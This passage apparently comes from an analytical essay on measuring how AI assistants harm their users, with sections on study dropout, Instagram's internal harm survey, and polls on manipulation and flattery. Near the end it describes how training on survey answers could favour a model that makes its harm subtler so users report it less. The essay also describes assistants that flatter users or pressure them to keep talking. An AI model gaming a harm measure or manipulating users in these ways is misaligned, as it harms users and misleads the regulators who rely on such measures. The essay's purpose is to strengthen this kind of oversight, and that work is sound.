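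| Kirk and colleagues | Daily and weekly ratings for four weeks | 89% |
| Sycophancy trial | Surveys after 12 sessions and every week for three weeks | 84% of those assigned a model |
| Fang and colleagues | Daily and weekly surveys for four weeks | 39% (981 of 2,539) |
| Zhao and colleagues | Eleven daily prompts and five longer surveys | 80%; of these, 87% answered two weeks later |
| Zhang and colleagues | One follow-up after about a year | 37% |

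Two of the four-week trials asked for daily effort, yet one kept 89% of its participants and the other 39%, so the schedule alone doesn't explain retention. Payment, recruitment and exclusion rules also differed. A sensible compromise would be to give everyone a short weekly survey, ask a random subset daily questions for a few days at a time, and follow up with everyone after three and twelve months.

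Mitchell and colleagues propose supplementing surveys with measures taken from conversations over time. In their example, ten mentions of depressive thoughts within one chat could be curiosity, but the same ten spread over ten weekly chats could be a warning sign. They also want developers to use such measures in training, so that models aren't optimized only for what people like in the moment. Their proposal still needs people's own accounts, because someone who stops mentioning depressive thoughts may have recovered or may have stopped confiding in the assistant.

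### People who leave because of the harm

The users of most interest may be those who drop out. Fang and colleagues excluded participants who missed the daily task three days in a row or returned a main survey more than 72 hours late. This is reasonable in a study of regular use, but it would have removed anyone who was so upset by a conversation that they avoided the chatbot for three days.

The one-year follow-up in the table comes from *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and later reached 439 of them. Most of the dropout occurred because about 60% of the original participants were no longer active on the recruitment platform, but the heaviest users were also less likely to return. The researchers adjusted for this by modeling each person's chance of returning, though they acknowledge that unobserved differences can remain.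 The model uses only participants' initial answers, so it can't account for harm that happened afterwards.

Of the 439 who returned, 108 had stopped using chatbots. Zhang and colleagues kept them in the analysis and recorded their use as zero, which is much better than dropping them. But a zero could mean that someone got bored or that they left after a frightening experience, so a harm survey should ask people why they stopped.

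An invented example shows how much dropout can matter. An assistant harms 100 of its 1,000 users. Sixty of the harmed users quit and ignore the follow-up survey, as do 180 of the 900 unharmed users. Of the 760 people who respond, 40 were harmed. Even with a 76% response rate, the apparent rate of harm is 5.3%, about half the true 10%. From the survey alone, researchers could say only that the rate lies between 4% (if none of the missing 240 were harmed) and 28% (if all of them were).

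Similar dropout rates across a trial's groups are reassuring but don't rule out bias, because people may leave each group for different reasons. They might leave a challenging assistant because it annoys them and a flattering one because they feel they have talked enough. Both the sycophancy trial and the deactivation study used a statistical method that assumes data are "missing at random", meaning that among people with the same recorded answers, those who leave would have answered like those who stay. That assumption fails if people leave because of a harm they haven't yet reported.

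The best remedy is to keep following people after they stop using the assistant, and to pay them for the final survey whether or not they still use it. Researchers can also pick a random sample of the missing people and try much harder to reach them. In the example, if they reached 60 of the 240 missing people and 15 had been harmed, they would estimate that 60 of the 240 had been harmed, which brings the overall rate back to 10%. Someone in the hospital or in the middle of a delusional episode may be unable to answer, so researchers should ask every participant at the start to name a relative or friend they may contact.

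## Surveys of people using deployed products

A trial shows how an assistant affects the participants, but not how common a harm is among all the product's users. To measure that, researchers have to ask a random sample of users the same questions. The best-documented industry example is a survey Instagram ran in the summer of 2021, and most of its design would also work for AI assistants.

### Instagram's survey of bad experiences

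Instagram ran the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF) survey to fill gaps in its existing data, according to internal slides from Instagram (2024) that became public in a court filing. The company couldn't easily compare its user reports, interviews and app store reviews because it collected each in a different way, and its existing survey, TRIPS, concentrated on experiences that broke Instagram's rules. BEEF covered 22 issues, whether or not they broke a rule, including serious ones such as bullying, unwanted sexual advances and self-harm, and annoyances such as too many ads or an app that kept crashing.

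The survey worked like this:

1. Each person answered questions about five of the 22 issues, chosen at random. For each issue, people could say that it had happened in the past week, that it had happened only before then, or that it had never happened.
2. If a person had experienced any of the five, the system picked one of those at random for follow-up questions. These covered how often it had happened, where in the app, what the person felt and for how long, and what they did about it.
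3. The researchers linked the answers to log data, such as country, time spent in the app and number of posts.
4. They compared users of the normal app with a "holdout" group, from whom Instagram had withheld the past half-year's changes by the teams working on users' well-being.

The middle answer option, "Yes, but more than 7 days ago", helps with a common memory problem. People asked only about the past week may include a memorable event from two weeks ago, because otherwise they would have to deny that it happened. The middle option lets them report the event accurately.

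Asking each respondent about only five of the 22 issues keeps the survey short, but only about 23% of respondents see any one issue and about 4% see any given pair. Researchers therefore need a very large sample to learn which problems tend to happen to the same people. They also need to weight the follow-up answers, because someone with four recent problems has a one-in-four chance of getting follow-ups about a particular one, while someone with a single problem is certain to get them. Without weighting, people with few problems will count for too much.

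Follow-up questions help product teams locate problems. Among people who had received unwanted sexual advances, 68.6% said it happened in direct messages, and 93.8% said they didn't know the sender. In an AI survey, equivalent questions could cover the topic of the conversation and whether the assistant had brought up something from an earlier chat.

The holdout group gave the researchers a baseline for the survey responses. People with the normal app reported fewer violent or disturbing images and less trouble posting than the holdout group, but more concern about how Instagram used their data. The researchers chose samples large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point. An AI company could make the same kind of comparison by keeping a random group of users on last month's version of its assistant.

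The best-known result is that 51.6% of the Instagram users surveyed had experienced at least one issue in the past week. Crashes and too many ads counted as issues, so this is not the share of users who suffered harm. Each person was also asked about only five of the 22 issues. If all 22 were equally common and independent, about 96% of people would have had at least one (1 − 0.484^(22/5)). Problems tend to cluster in the same people, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 51.6%. The share of users with at least one harm therefore depends heavily on how many harms the survey asks about, and an AI company could lower its figure by asking about fewer.

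How often people have an experience doesn't show how harmful it is. When the researchers multiplied the share of people who had an experience by its average frequency, seeing too many ads ranked first, above seeing someone else get bullied. Ranking AI harms the same way would probably put wordy answers above bad medical advice, unless the ranking also accounted for severity.

### Rule violations and users' answers

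Arturo Bejar, an engineer who led Facebook's user-safety work from 2009 to 2015, returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram's well-being team. In October 2021 he emailed Mark Zuckerberg and other executives about the gap between what users said in surveys and what the company told the public. He later gave the figures to a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023). Each week 51% of people had a negative experience, 1% of those reported the content, and 2% of those who reported it got it taken down. For a million users, that is 510,000 people with a negative experience, 5,100 reports and about 100 removals. Some of the gap is expected, because problems such as crashes can't be reported as offensive content. Even so, a count of reports would have missed nearly all the bullying and harassment.

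Bejar mainly criticized a statistic that Meta, Instagram's owner, calls "prevalence", which measures how often people see content that breaks the company's rules. During his earlier years at Facebook, well over 90% of the issues that users reported broke no rule. In half of the cases that teenagers described as their most intense bad experiences, the content looked harmless to outsiders. A remark such as "nice shoes" could be friendly or cruel depending on who wrote it, and only the recipient would know.

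*Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude Images* (Rozen) reports that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in a March 2025 deposition and said Meta doesn't generally share their results. A Meta spokesperson said the 19% in the headline came from users' answers in 2021, not from a review of posts.

One of Bejar's own figures supports this objection. The first results showed that 24.4% of 13- to 15-year-olds had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week, but Instagram's researchers later revised the figure to 13%. An estimate that can fall by almost half should be checked before it is publicized. But 13% in a week is still a very large number of children, and counting rule violations would not have produced a better estimate, because many unwanted messages break no rule.

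The two kinds of figure also have different denominators. Suppose 5 in every 10,000 posts that people see break a rule, a prevalence of 0.05%. Someone who sees 2,000 posts a week would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one violation, if violations are spread evenly. A company's low prevalence figure and its users' much higher rate of reported exposure can therefore both be accurate.

Policy-based counts would work even less well for AI assistants, because a flattering reply about a quarrel breaks no content rule and would never be counted. But a survey could miss flattery too, because users may not recognize it, whereas a teenager answering the Instagram survey would know if they had received an unwanted sexual message.

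### The Neely indices

Independent researchers can also run such surveys, without a company's permission. The University of Southern California's Neely Center has done this for social media since March 2023. It asks members of the Understanding America Study, a nationally representative panel that researchers survey repeatedly, about their positive and negative experiences on each platform.

Asking the same questions about every platform makes it possible to compare them, which a company can't do by surveying only its own users. According to Motyl's list of reports, *USC Marshall Neely Ethics & Technology Indices*, users of Nextdoor, Facebook, TikTok and Reddit had fewer negative experiences in early 2024 than a year before, while Instagram and X showed less improvement. By January 2025, negative experiences were mostly holding steady.

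The center's AI index is less developed. *Tracking Chat-Based AI Tool Adoption, Uses, and Experiences* (Motyl, Narang and Fast, 2024) has the latest AI results on the list, from an October 2023 survey of 9,936 US adults. Only 18% had used a chatbot, 66% of them out of curiosity. Just 4% had used one for help with their mental health. These results predate most of today's use, so the survey is mainly of interest for its questions.

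Users answered "How harmful do you find AI applications such as ChatGPT, Bard, or Bing Chat?" and then explained their answer in a sentence or two. In their ratings, 51% called the tools at least somewhat harmful, and 11% called them very or extremely harmful. But in their explanations, most respondents described the tools as not harmful. Those who mentioned harms worried mainly about layoffs, students cheating, and people spreading false information without checking it. These are largely concerns about society, which the ratings alone would not have shown. Someone could choose "very harmful" without having had a bad experience, so the 51% measures opinion more than experienced harm.

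### What users of assistants report

More recent surveys come closer to personal experience. *Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025) surveyed 500 US adults who used large language models (LLMs). *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) surveyed 1,505 adults, 1,163 of them users. Rainie and Anderson worked for a center at Elon University, which also produced a 2026 poll report titled *The Rise of AI Companions*. That report covers 1,000 people who had used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. It is unrelated to the Character.AI study of the same title by Zhang and colleagues.

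| Survey | Experience | Share who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Rainie, January 2025 | Ever felt manipulated by an LLM | 21% |
| | Ever felt flattered | 23% |
| | Made a significant mistake or bad decision by relying on wrong information | 23% |
| Rainie and Anderson, May 2026 | Felt manipulated | 22% |
| | Felt overly dependent on LLMs for answers | 39% |
| Elon companion poll, May 2026 | The bot at times agrees with them too much | 35% |
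| | It at times wants to keep them talking | 27% |
| | It at times makes them feel less in touch with reality | 15% |

About a fifth of users say they have felt manipulated. In the 2025 survey, 4% said it had happened a lot, 7% sometimes and 10% "not very often". The text of that report says 23% made a bad decision "a lot of the time or sometimes", but the correct figure is about 11%, because the full results show that over half of that 23% chose "not very often".

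None of these questions has a recall period as short as Instagram's seven days. "Ever" questions are poor at tracking change. The figures of 21% and 22% are also weak evidence about any trend, because only 239 people answered the manipulation question in 2025, with a margin of error of 7.5 percentage points.

The answers of the 67% of users who said in 2025 that they had never felt flattered are harder to interpret. Some may have received no flattery, while others may have taken it for a fair assessment. Rainie and Anderson found that 66% of users compare answers with sources other than LLMs, yet 73% follow an assistant's recommendations at least sometimes. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful, but people can also say this about wrong information.

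The companion poll defined companion users broadly, counting anyone who had used AI to amuse themselves in the past six months as well as people who used it for romantic chat. The share who felt less in touch with reality was 15% overall, but it could be much higher among people who used AI for romantic chat and lower among those who used it for amusement.

Turning such shares into numbers of people is risky too. The Pew Research Center found in 2026 that 49% of US adults use chatbots, but Rainie and Anderson found that 65% had used an LLM in the past week alone. With about 270 million US adults, 22% of users would be 29 million people by the first figure and 39 million by the second. Rainie and Anderson also describe the 65% as a rise from 52% in early 2025, but the 52% were people who had *ever* used an LLM. Only about 27% used one at least several times a week, so regular use may have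 risen much more.

### When most reports of a rare harm are wrong

Suppose an assistant has caused 1% of its users a certain harm in the past month. A survey question about it has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 98%, which would be excellent for manipulation. Among 10,000 users, the results would be:

- Of the 100 affected users, 60 say yes.
- Of the 9,900 unaffected users, 198 say yes (2%).

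In total, 258 people report the harm, or 2.58%. This is more than double the true rate, and 77% of the reports are wrong (198 / 258). Of the 100 people who were affected, 40 don't report it. False reports outnumber true ones because far more people were unaffected than affected.

If researchers know the sensitivity and specificity, they can correct the rate:

true prevalence = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

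Here this gives (0.0258 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01, the true value. The same calculation recovers an assistant's error rate from users' reports of false answers. It works only if the assumed error rates are right, as the table shows for the same 2.58%.

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 98% | 1.0% |
| 40% | 98% | 1.5% |
| 80% | 98% | 0.7% |
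| 60% | 99% | 2.7% |
| 60% | 97.5% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 97% | Below zero |

A large error in the assumed sensitivity changes the corrected prevalence by half or less, but an error of one percentage point in specificity can nearly triple it or produce an impossible value. An experiment could estimate these error rates, but with 400 people using a neutral assistant, an estimated specificity of 98% would have a margin of error of about 1.4 points, and the corrected prevalence could be anything from zero to over 3%. Researchers would need about 3,000 unaffected people to reduce the margin to half a point.

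Error rates from one study may also be wrong for another. The direct question in the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues had a sensitivity of about 22% and a specificity of about 90%. Applying those figures to the 22% of users who told Rainie and Anderson they had felt manipulated gives an estimated true rate of 100%. With a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 98%, the estimate would be 34%. Neither result is believable, because the bookshop question concerned a single chat about books, while the survey question covered people's experience with LLMs in general.

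The formula also shows how mistaken answers could account for Instagram's revision. If 13% of young teenagers had received unwanted advances, and all of them said so, about 13% of the others would have had to say yes by mistake to produce the original 24.4%. They might have counted an older incident, or a message that was merely odd. This calculation is illustrative and does not describe how Instagram's researchers arrived at the lower number.

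Comparing randomly assigned groups avoids much of the error from false reports. Suppose an update lowers the true rate from 2% to 1%, and reports fall from 3.16% to 2.58%. Both reported figures are too high, but the false reports nearly cancel out in the difference, so the survey correctly shows an improvement. This is a strong argument for holdout groups. However, reliably detecting a difference this small would take about 13,000 answers for each version. The comparison would also be misleading if the update changed the error rates, for example by making flattery harder to notice.

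### Missing people and machine-written answers

Margins of error account for chance in who is sampled, but not for differences between people who answer and people who don't. If an assistant has harmed 5% of its users, and 8% of harmed users answer an in-app survey compared with 4% of the rest, harmed users will make up 9.5% of respondents, almost twice their true share. If harmed users were less likely than others to answer, the estimate would be too low.

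Researchers usually weight their results so that respondents match the population on known characteristics. The companion poll recruited people from the online panel of YouGov, a polling firm, and weighted them by age, gender, race, education, region, home ownership and vote in the 2024 election. Weighting corrects for imbalances such as having too few older people, but not for harmed users being more or less willing to answer than other people of the same age and background. Rainie's 2025 survey drew on a panel that also offers telephone interviews, though only two of the 500 respondents used the phone.

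In-app surveys also miss people who have stopped using the product. Rainie and Anderson found that 51% of users had abandoned a particular bot because it performed poorly or was inaccurate. A survey of the general public could still reach those people.

Others start the survey but don't finish it. On Instagram, 67.5% of respondents reached the end. Age was the last question, so the researchers had no self-reported age for the remaining third. Surveys about AI assistants should put any questions needed to compare groups near the start. Better wording can also help people finish. When Bejar's earlier team at Facebook rewrote its reporting form with teenagers' help, the share of 13- to 14-year-olds who completed it rose from 11% to 82%, even though the new form had more steps. The team also offered help that matched the problem, so the increase can't be attributed to wording alone.

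Careless answers distort survey results most when a harm is rare. If 4% of respondents click at random on a yes/no question, about half of them will say yes, which is enough to produce the roughly 2% of false reports in the example above. Researchers can look for people who answer implausibly fast or contradict themselves. They can also ask whether respondents have used an assistant that doesn't exist, and check how many of those who say yes also report rare harms. But removing everyone who seems careless may also exclude people who answered erratically because they were distressed or tired.

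A newer problem is that people who take paid surveys can have an AI agent fill them in, and 20% of the LLM users in Rainie and Anderson's survey had already built a custom agent. A model gives fluent, consistent answers, so it would pass most checks for carelessness and could even raise Cronbach's alpha. If 3% of responses came from models, and 30% of those reported a harm whose true rate was 1%, the measured rate would be 1.9%. The people who rely most on assistants may also be the most likely to delegate a questionnaire to one, in which case researchers would be analyzing a model's guesses in place of the answers they most needed.

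Careful recruitment is the best protection. Researchers can invite a random sample of known people, as probability panels do, instead of letting anyone sign up for as many surveys as they like. They can also interview a random subset by phone or in person and see whether the results match. A company can check that an account has real conversations from the recall period, although the account holder could still hand the survey to someone else or to a machine. Trick questions designed to catch machines will probably work only until the next model comes out.

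### Who should run the survey

An AI company has a complete list of its accounts and their conversation logs, and it can withhold an update from a random group of users. But it also has a reason to keep bad results private. Independent researchers can publish whatever they find, but they reach few users of any one product. In Rainie and Anderson's survey, 9% of adults had used Claude in the past week, which would be about 135 people. A figure of 22% for that group would have a margin of error of at least 7 points. Also, 41% of adults use two or more chatbots, so researchers can't tell from a general question about feeling manipulated which chatbot was responsible.

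An independent body and the company could sensibly divide the work to combine their strengths. The independent body would write the questions, choose the sampling rules and receive the answers directly. The company would send invitations to a random sample of accounts and supply log data only for people who consented. All surveys would use the same core questions, and a separate survey of the general public would reach former users.

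Companies are unlikely to run these surveys voluntarily. The Instagram slides became evidence in a lawsuit, and Meta had to answer for their contents, while companies that had never surveyed their users had no such results to hand over. A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that it is safest not to ask. Bejar wants governments to require such measurement and make the results public, and suggests that social media companies report on quarterly earnings calls what percentage of teenagers received unwanted advances. If every company had to survey its users, doing so would no longer put a company at a disadvantage.

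### When the score becomes a target

Publishing a score would change how companies behave, which is its purpose. According to Bejar, metrics at Meta determine how many people work in a department, and employees have concrete incentives to improve them. A problem without a metric gets little attention. Outside scores can also help people inside a company. The USC Neely Center quotes a Nextdoor director who said the center's index gave "external validation" for points he had been making internally.

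The same incentives reward a company for lowering the score by any means. It could invite people to respond right after a pleasant conversation, bury the survey in a menu, or have the assistant remind users how helpful it has been. Fixed sampling rules would prevent most of this, but they wouldn't stop a company from changing the assistant so that users noticed less of the harm.

Training a model directly on the survey answers would make that much more likely. Suppose an assistant harms 10% of users and 30% of those harmed report it, so 3% of all users report harm. One change to the model halves the harm and lowers the reported rate to 1.5%. Another leaves the harm at 10% but makes it so subtle that only 10% of those harmed report it, which lowers the reported rate to 1%. A training process that rewards fewer reports will favor the second change, even if no one at the company intends it.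 Training on thumbs ratings carries the same risk, but training on a harm survey is worse in one respect, because regulators and the public would be relying on the survey to catch the problem.

There is still a case for acting on the answers. If thousands of users say that an assistant makes them feel guilty about leaving, its developer should train it to stop. Users know best whether they feel guilty, so in this case a fall in reports is closer to a fall in harm. Developers could use the survey to find the behavior, read conversations that consenting users share, and train against the behavior as judged by reviewers, while keeping the survey answers out of the reward. An independent body should also withhold some survey questions and log reviews from the company, so that at least some of the evidence comes from measures the company hasn't been able to optimize.

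### Laws and regulators

The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *AI Chatbots* (2026) counts around 100 chatbot bills in US state legislatures that year, 16 of which became law. It also cites a Pew finding that 64% of American teenagers use chatbots. The Elon surveys cover only adults, so legislators who want to protect minors have little representative evidence about what minors experience. Instagram's survey, which included 13-year-olds, shows that such evidence can be collected.

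Regulators could use the results in several ways, each requiring a different strength of evidence. The US Federal Trade Commission can order companies to answer detailed questions about their business, so it could ask for internal surveys and holdout comparisons. A sudden rise in reports of pressure after an update would be a good reason to ask for them, even if many reports were mistaken. State legislatures could require the same core questions from every large provider and publish the results side by side, if someone had first tested the questions for differential item functioning.

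Penalties require much more evidence than a survey can provide. The European Union's AI Act prohibits certain AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior in ways that cause significant harm. A survey in which 22% of users say they felt manipulated can't establish the technique, the distortion or the harm. A regulator would need conversation logs, company documents or an experiment to prove a violation, though the survey could help it decide which product to investigate. A low survey score also shouldn't count as a defense.
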